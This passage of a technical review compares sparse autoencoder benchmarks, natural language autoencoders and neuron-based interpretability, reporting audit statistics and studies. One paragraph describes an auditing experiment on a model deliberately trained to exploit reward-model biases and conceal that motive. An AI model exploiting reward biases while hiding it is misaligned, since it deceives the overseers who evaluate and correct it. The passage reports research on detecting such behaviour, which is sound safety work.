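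Sparse probing generally worked best at a medium L0, but the best results with a single latent came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. Karvonen and colleagues leave unlearning out of their summary of L0 trends. The unlearning test also has a more basic weakness, because Gemma 2 2B had enough knowledge to give meaningful results on only one of the existing question sets.

The design of the SAE also mattered. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries, had the best results on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP when L0 was between 40 and 200, but they ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered when L0 was below 100. Someone choosing an SAE from the usual plot of sparsity against reconstruction would have rejected the design that did best on five of the eight tests.

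Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead above an L0 of 200, which suggests that the nested dictionaries mainly repair damage from a low L0. They also had no lead on SCR with Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size, since a small model probably represents concepts such as professions less clearly.

### How far can we trust the scores?

Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, audited six of its tests in 2026. One was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses each classifier's settings by testing them on held-out parts of the training data (cross-validation).

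A test should give the same SAE about the same score every time. Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. If someone tests two SAEs once each, their scores must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of these runs before we can be 95% confident that the difference is real:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
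|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, five datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 20 latents removed | 0.263 | 0.03 |
| TPP, 20 latents removed | 0.045 | 0.06 |

On TPP, two SAEs would have to differ by more than this SAE's entire score to be distinguishable from noise. The overall RAVEL score is very stable, although each of its two parts has a standard deviation of almost 0.02. The parts evidently vary in opposite directions, so only their average is reliable.

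Scores should also rise as an SAE trains, but some TPP and SCR scores fell. Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with L0s of 50 and 100 on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them at intervals. With 50 or more latents removed, TPP fell during training for all four SAEs. With 20 latents removed, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs by about 0.07 per billion tokens. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs for a randomly initialised Pythia 1B scored higher on TPP than SAEs for the trained model. They warn against comparing TPP scores between models, because classifiers for the random model start from a lower accuracy.

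Chanin checked SCR and TPP more strictly on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset whose true features are known. The audit compared 35 trained SAEs, with L0 values from 15 to 45, against a perfect dictionary built by hand with the correct directions and strengths for the 4,096 most common features. With 10 latents removed, the perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 removed, SAEs with more accurate directions tended to have lower SCR scores (a rank correlation of −0.64). TPP scores with 10 latents removed were unrelated to the accuracy of the directions, and tended to be lower for SAEs whose latents fired more accurately (a correlation of −0.69).

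Chanin therefore advises against using SCR or TPP. Sparse probing did much better, with scores that correlated with the accuracy of the directions at 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that involved at least one feature the SAE had room to represent. The version with 113 datasets was the most reliable test overall. Its scores were nearly the same on every run, improved throughout training, and distinguished the four SAEs better than any other test except the reconstruction tests.

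Even this version has limits. An SAE that Chanin gave random weights, with its L0 matched to that of a trained SAE, scored 0.745, compared with 0.881 for the trained one. The probe also uses only the latents' values, not their decoder directions. Chanin confirmed this by showing that the probing score stayed the same after the directions were shuffled, although shuffling them would ruin any attempt to edit the model.

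None of the tests is good at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction or the share of latents in use. We should therefore put little weight on small score differences between SAEs with, say, L0s of 80 and 100.

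### Which results about L0 survive the audit?

The peak in SCR scores at medium L0 and the higher TPP scores at high L0 no longer count as evidence. TPP scores may even have been higher at high L0 because latents that fire at the wrong times raise them. In the artificial data, the SAEs that did well on TPP tended to have such latents, and for most designs this fault grows with L0.

Without SCR and TPP, the case for Matryoshka SAEs rests on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, and is still respectable. Chanin didn't audit the absorption test, but Jin and colleagues measured lower absorption rates for Matryoshka SAEs on two of three models, which supports that case.

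The RAVEL result is the best surviving evidence that a high L0 helps with edits, because the score is so repeatable. It comes from one layer of one small model, however, and nobody can check it on artificial data, since the test needs a real language model to answer the questions. Part of the advantage may also come from better reconstruction. In this test, the model receives the edited reconstruction without the error vector, so at a low L0 it has to answer with more of the original activation missing. (Karvonen and colleagues left the error out because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02.)

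A successful edit is also better evidence of usefulness than of faithfulness. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, illustrates this with a model whose activation has three numbers and whose output is the sum of the last two. Input A gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and the output 1. Input B gives (0, 0, 0) and the output 0. If we copy A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B, B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, matching A's. The edit works, but without it the two outputs differ only because of the third number, which the edit does not change.

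The evidence on absorption is less settled. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at high L0, as Chanin and colleagues had in their original study. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports the opposite trend, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 3B. The absorption score also does not count false alarms, which become more common at high L0.

The evidence still supports the finding that codes with a low L0 get higher automated interpretability scores. The score is fairly repeatable, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports the same trend on all three of its models. But the trend could arise partly because rarely firing latents are easy to score well on, which the audit did not address.

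SAEBench's original five datasets are weak evidence that sparse probing works best at a medium L0, because the test is noisy and all the SAEs scored within a narrow range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a peak near 200 across more than 100 tasks, which is more convincing. The remaining results therefore favour an L0 of about 200 or more for detecting concepts and editing facts, and a lower one for describing latents in words. Most of the public SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below about 200, so they are better suited to describing latents than to detecting concepts or editing facts.

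### Do readable latents steer a model better?

To steer a model, researchers add a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes, which should push the text towards the latent's concept:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's direction, $m_i$ is its scale (for example, its highest activation) and $\alpha$ is a strength the researcher chooses. The formula doesn't depend on how many latents are active, so L0 affects steering mainly through the directions the SAE learns in training.

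In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether more interpretable SAEs steer better. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering three models, five designs and six L0 levels from 50 to 820. They steered with 100 latents from each SAE while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a text rated 0 on any of them gets 0.

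Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30. This means that in about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE also steered better. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| L0 | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
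| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Only the correlation at an L0 of 50 is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The 15 SAEs at each level come from three models, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between the models rather than between the SAEs.

The table shows how well interpretability predicts steering at each L0, but it doesn't show whether sparser SAEs steer better. The evidence on that is indirect. In four of the five designs, interpretability and steering had a correlation of 0.32 to 0.42 across L0 levels and models. Sparser SAEs also tended to have more interpretable latents, so they may have steered somewhat better. In the fifth design, Gated SAEs, the correlation was −0.20.

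Most latents steered badly. The average score was 0.13 to 0.17, depending on the model. A score of 0.15 is what we would get if one text in 13 were perfect and all the others failed. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for latents with a large effect on the model's output. They amplified one latent at a time after the words "From my experience," and measured the change in the log-probability of the most likely next token. Then they steered only with latents that caused large changes:

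| Model | All 100 latents | Earlier selection method | New selection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The new method at least doubled the score on every model without changing the SAEs or their L0. Some of the improvement may be luck, because Wang and colleagues tried several selections for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

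They also report that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after selection, with a correlation of −0.07. But this is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score afterwards. It was also close to zero at every L0 level. More interpretable SAEs therefore don't gain more from selection, but interpretability may still be related to how well the selected latents steer, because an SAE that steered poorly at first can make a large percentage gain and still end up worse than the others.

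### Simpler methods often do better

These experiments mostly compare SAEs with other SAEs, but people can also choose methods that don't need an SAE. Someone who wants to detect a known concept and has labelled examples can train a classifier directly on the activations. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared such classifiers with ones trained on SAE latents. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE versions did worse when labels were scarce or noisy, and when the test data differed from the training data.

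Other studies have reported that SAEs improve classification, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the choice of baseline affects this result. One positive study compared a classifier that combined SAE latents from many tokens with one that used only the last token's activation. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested a direct classifier that could use all tokens, and much of the SAE's apparent advantage came from the weaker baseline.

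For steering, the simple alternatives to SAEs are prompting the model and using a difference in means, the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. On AxBench, a steering benchmark from Wu and colleagues (2025), SAEs performed worse than both. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got similar negative results on a safety-related probing task in 2025 and gave SAE research a lower priority.

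Lamsiyah and colleagues report how well several methods made Llama 3.1 8B reply in a chosen language, using a benchmark in 32 languages. Scores range from 0 to 100 and combine using the right language with giving a relevant answer. Steering with a difference in means scored 84.5 when it was computed on the original activations and 42.3 when it was computed on SAE latents. A plain request in English scored 67.7. The two steering methods acted at different layers, and SAEs were available for only five layers, so the choice of layer could account for some of the gap.

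SAEs also score lower than a supervised method on RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that learns its own directions for each kind of fact, and it scored 0.87. The Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's audit scored 0.71, although the SAE method also uses labelled examples to choose its latents.

A large gain from an SAE can also come from a weak starting point. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed, researchers amplified a group of sentiment latents in Gemma 2 2B and measured how well the model classified film reviews. Amplification raised the F1 score from 45 to 82 with the worst of four prompts, but only from 86 to 89 with the best. Someone using the worst prompt would therefore have gained more by switching to the best one, which scored 86 without the SAE, than by amplifying the latents.

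### Would a higher L0 close the gap?

Some of these failures might simply reflect a badly chosen L0. For classifiers, we can work out which part of the gap L0 could affect. A linear classifier adds up the numbers in the activation with a weight $w$ for each. Since the activation is the sum of the latents' contributions and the error vector, its reading splits into

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

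A classifier that can use every latent can reproduce everything on the right side of the equation except the error term. A higher L0 makes the error smaller, so it should reduce this loss. But the classifier then has to learn weights for tens of thousands of latents instead of 2,304 activation values, which may be harder with few labels. If the classifier can use only a few latents, those latents may also not match the concept. Probing performance peaks at an L0 near 200, which suggests that raising L0 helps with this problem too, but only up to about that value.

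Poor reconstruction can't directly explain the result on reply languages. In that experiment, the researchers added the error vector back after the edit:

$$x_{\text{edited}} = x + \sum_i (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

where $z_i'$ is the latent's new value. The edit therefore changed only what the researchers meant to change, however much the SAE had left out. A low L0 could still have hurt by giving the SAE worse directions to steer with.

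A single bad setting doesn't explain the low steering scores of Wang and colleagues either, since their averages cover L0 values from 50 to 820. Their results suggest that the choice of latents is a large part of the problem. In unlearning, the layer seems to matter more. Karvonen and colleagues tested Gemma Scope SAEs at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and the unlearning score at the last of the three was close to zero at every width.

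An SAE is at a disadvantage to a supervised method at any L0, because the supervised method is trained on the concept it will detect or change, while the SAE learns its dictionary without being given that concept. We should therefore expect the supervised method to do better when the concept is known and good labels exist. To find out how much of its lead comes from the SAE's L0, researchers would have to compare it with SAEs at many L0 values, using the same model, layer and labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a similar experiment that varies the dictionary, how latents are selected and how edits are applied, while matching the labels and the effort spent on tuning.

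### Finding concepts nobody has named

A supervised classifier can't help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. An SAE can list candidate concepts without labeled data, and the same list can be used for many questions. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore think the case for SAEs is strongest in exploration and in comparisons across many questions. For a known target, they recommend starting with a supervised classifier, or with a direct steering direction if the aim is to control the output.

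SAEs do well against other methods that use no labels. In SAEBench, they scored clearly higher on interpretability than neurons or principal components. Their best single latents also detected concepts better than the best single entries of the activation, whose accuracy was only 0.65. The base64 latent that split in a larger dictionary is a small example of a discovery made without labels.

Lamsiyah and colleagues list several other uses that depend on a large vocabulary of concepts. Researchers have used SAEs to identify what changed in a model after further training, choose training data and find topics in collections of text. To help search queries match documents in other languages, one team removed the parts of a text's embedding that reflect its language, and search results improved. The same kind of latent did poorly at controlling the language of replies, so success depends on the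 task as well as the latent.

The evidence that SAEs help researchers discover unknown concepts is weaker than the evidence against using SAEs for known ones. It consists largely of case studies and arguments, and we can't infer from a striking example how many other concepts the SAE missed or which L0 is best for discovery. With a low L0, researchers have fewer latents to read for each text and somewhat better descriptions of them, but latents are more likely to mix concepts and general latents are more likely to have gaps. These faults may matter less in exploration than in monitoring, because a researcher who finds a promising concept can collect examples of it and train an ordinary classifier to detect it.

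## Can an explanation be useful without a sparse learned code?

Two approaches from 2026 can reveal concepts nobody has labelled without training a sparse dictionary, and so share the main attraction of SAEs. One translates an activation into plain English, and the other reads the network's own neurons.

### Rebuilding an activation from a paragraph

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) encodes and decodes activations as an SAE does, but its code is a short text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation $x$ in place of one token's input vector and writes a text $t$ about it. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the text and outputs a vector. Training minimises the average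 of

$$\|x - R(t)\|^2, \qquad t \sim V(x)$$

The loss has no penalty on active units. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer has to learn by trial and error because a choice of words doesn't change smoothly. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely.

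This loss doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. To make the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on text from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and lists the four or five features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. After this warm start, the NLA explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the main training raises this to 60–80%. A further penalty helps keep the text readable by holding the verbalizer close to its initial style.

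### What the text reveals

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the text in five settings where they knew what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training on three Claude models, though some gains were small. On classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A language model with access to the original passage would do well on all five tests. The tests therefore measure an NLA's progress, but not its advantage over reading the input.

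Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, the model answered more accurately from NLA explanations of four to eight of its activations than from the document. The activations probably held information that the model couldn't put into an answer. The advantage depends on the reader, however, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better with just the document.

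An NLA might also guess the surrounding text and describe that instead of the activation. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. On identical text containing none of the secret words, the explanations named a model's own word at 12–25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The explanations therefore do carry information from the activation.

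Some of that information affects what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the NLA text mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the text to mention a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it.

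### An audit with and without NLAs

The most practical test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about a study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then questioned the model and inspected its activations to find the motive behind its odd habits.

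According to Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive in 12–15% of attempts. Without an NLA they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAE latents pointed to individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not to the reward-model bias that connected them.

This is good evidence that an explanation can be useful without a sparse learned code, but the NLA still missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts. Its verbalizer also began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented study, an advantage the SAE didn't have. The layer also mattered, since explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer named specific biases but never mentioned reward models. The NLA added nothing when agents could search only the pretraining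 documents, where a plain search worked well, but it raised the success rate when they could search all the training data.

### Good reconstructions from false statements

NLA text contains many false statements. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean history might name a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the theme were right more often than specific details, and that statements were more reliable when they recurred at several nearby tokens. The overall rate of false statements stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved.

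A high reconstruction score doesn't rule out such errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a wrong account of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a version of this claim. For example, if the verbalizer swapped "cat" and "dog" in everything it wrote and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person would read about the wrong animal.

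*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA whose warm start used deliberately bad guesses reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In normally trained NLAs, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Larger models may do better, since the Claude NLAs showed no such decline.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time in explanations from a released NLA and measured the effect on reconstruction. The effect was detectable for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to depend on the explanation's gist.

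NLA explanations are therefore little help to a reader who needs details. Denamganaï asked a language model to pick the true account of a conversation from close variants with one or two altered claims. Scores were scaled so that 0% is its performance with unrelated evidence and 100% is perfect. It scored 12% with NLA explanations for one model and about 25% for another, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation. In a separate test, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this influence from the activation, but the NLA text never mentioned the hint.

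As with SAEs, explanations can become less useful as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first part of training, NLAs became worse at revealing a book's period, or the method the model used to solve a maths problem, while reconstruction kept improving. A short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the text more accurate, but applying this reward throughout training made the text vague.

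### A limit on words instead of active units

Šekrst and Geld point out that any autoencoder needs a restricted code, since it could otherwise copy its input. For an NLA, the restriction is a maximum text length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text under 500 tokens and train on passages longer than that, so the verbalizer can't quote the whole passage. The NLAs they released for open models produce shorter text, averaging 130 tokens and reaching 150 at most, according to Torrielli and colleagues. The warm start also encourages a short list of points. Within the limit, the loss doesn't reward shorter text.

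We can compare this limit with L0 by counting bits. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats the number of active latents as a measure of the information needed to transmit an SAE's code. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, so 130 tokens can carry at most about 2,240. An active latent in an SAE of width 65,536 takes about 23 bits by the description-length formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues, so 2,240 bits are enough for 97 active latents. Ordinary English carries much less than the maximum because most words are partly predictable. At GPT-2's loss of 3.139, or about 4.5 bits per token, 130 tokens carry about 590 bits, enough for 26 active latents. An NLA explanation is therefore about as brief as a typical sparse code.

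Text achieves this brevity by combining words that the reader already knows, such as "blue" and "square". An SAE needs a separate latent for the combination to describe a blue square with one active unit. An NLA can't shorten its code by inventing new units, because its vocabulary is fixed before training.

However, words in an explanation can take on new meanings during training. In Dingeto's synthetic tests, all five standard training runs produced private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in the Claude NLAs, where paraphrasing the text or translating it into French barely affected reconstruction.

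NLAs thus still need a short code, but they don't need a penalty on active units. They also give up an advantage of SAEs, where each latent makes a known linear contribution to the reconstruction. In an NLA, nobody can tell which part of the activation produced a given sentence. Researchers could test whether brevity itself helps by training NLAs with different token limits and comparing how accurate and useful their texts are.

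### Pruning a network's own neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, study the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without a learned code. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them.

In each pass through the model, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs in these blocks. The model's next-token loss rose by only 2.9%. If the original loss was 2, for example, the rise is 0.058, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 6%. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative outputs, and most of their influence came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of their ranges.

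Keeping only the strongest neuron outputs is much like what a TopK SAE does with its latents, except that the network's own training determined what each neuron responds to and how it affects later layers. Sparsity is imposed when a researcher trains a second model to use few units, and native when most of the network's own units are already weak or unimportant on a given input.

Native sparsity doesn't necessarily produce a short list of active neurons. If a layer has 5,000 neurons and 7.8% are active, the list has 390 neurons, far more than the number of active latents in most SAEs. But the list may be shorter for a single task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced the units responsible for particular outputs and found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

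### Can people understand the neurons that remain?

A neuron is certainly part of the network's computation, whereas an SAE latent might not correspond to anything in it. But the case for explaining a network with its neurons depends on whether they are interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues' rater couldn't find a meaning for the median neuron in a one-layer model.

Tigges and colleagues looked at what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, then grouped its firings by function. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a Colorado neuron had a rare second function related to tornadoes.

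AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways. Given a description, a language model could tell text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles the text that activates a specialised neuron. In a harder test, the language model predicted the neuron's output on each token, and these predictions replaced the real values where the neuron fired strongly. The predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Agents also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore capture something that makes the neurons fire, though they may not cover every cause.

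Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as a baseline. This matters because automated methods can find a theme almost anywhere, as the high interpretability scores of partly random SAEs showed. The baseline also tests whether sparsity is specific to the network's neurons. If it is, random directions should be harder to describe than neurons, because each one mixes many neurons. For example, if each neuron fires strongly on 6% of tokens, independently of the others, a direction that mixes 100 of them will include at least one strong output on 99.8% of tokens.

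Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme offer separate support. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from the texts that activate it, but its effect on the output is simple. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented related concepts. An explanation of even one fact may therefore need a long list of neurons.

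Neurons were also useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

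### How far does the case for neurons extend?

In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes a much broader working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples of polysemantic neurons, and that most neurons in modern networks have related jobs. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative ends separately and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of these ends have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood.

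Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how strongly a neuron must fire for the firing to count. Counting weak firings tends to add related topics. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This may explain part of the contrast with Bricken and colleagues, who sampled texts from the whole range of each neuron's activation. They also studied a much smaller model.

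The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) wants to see the same tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens that trigger strange behaviour, and patterns that a model must learn from its prompt. Safety researchers care about unfamiliar inputs like these, and an output that is weak on ordinary text could be strong on them. Pruning that reduces performance by 2.9% on average could also reduce it much more on a rare but important task.

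Reading neurons therefore still relies on sparsity, but applies it when selecting units, not when learning them. The method ignores most neurons on each input, and the researcher chooses the cut-off. Pruning can't cause composition or absorption the way an SAE's sparsity penalty can, because the neurons exist before pruning begins. But the network's own training can still divide concepts in inconvenient ways. In Cammarata's image models, a small network had a single neuron for cars, while larger ones had neurons for specific cars, which resembles feature splitting even though no SAE was involved.
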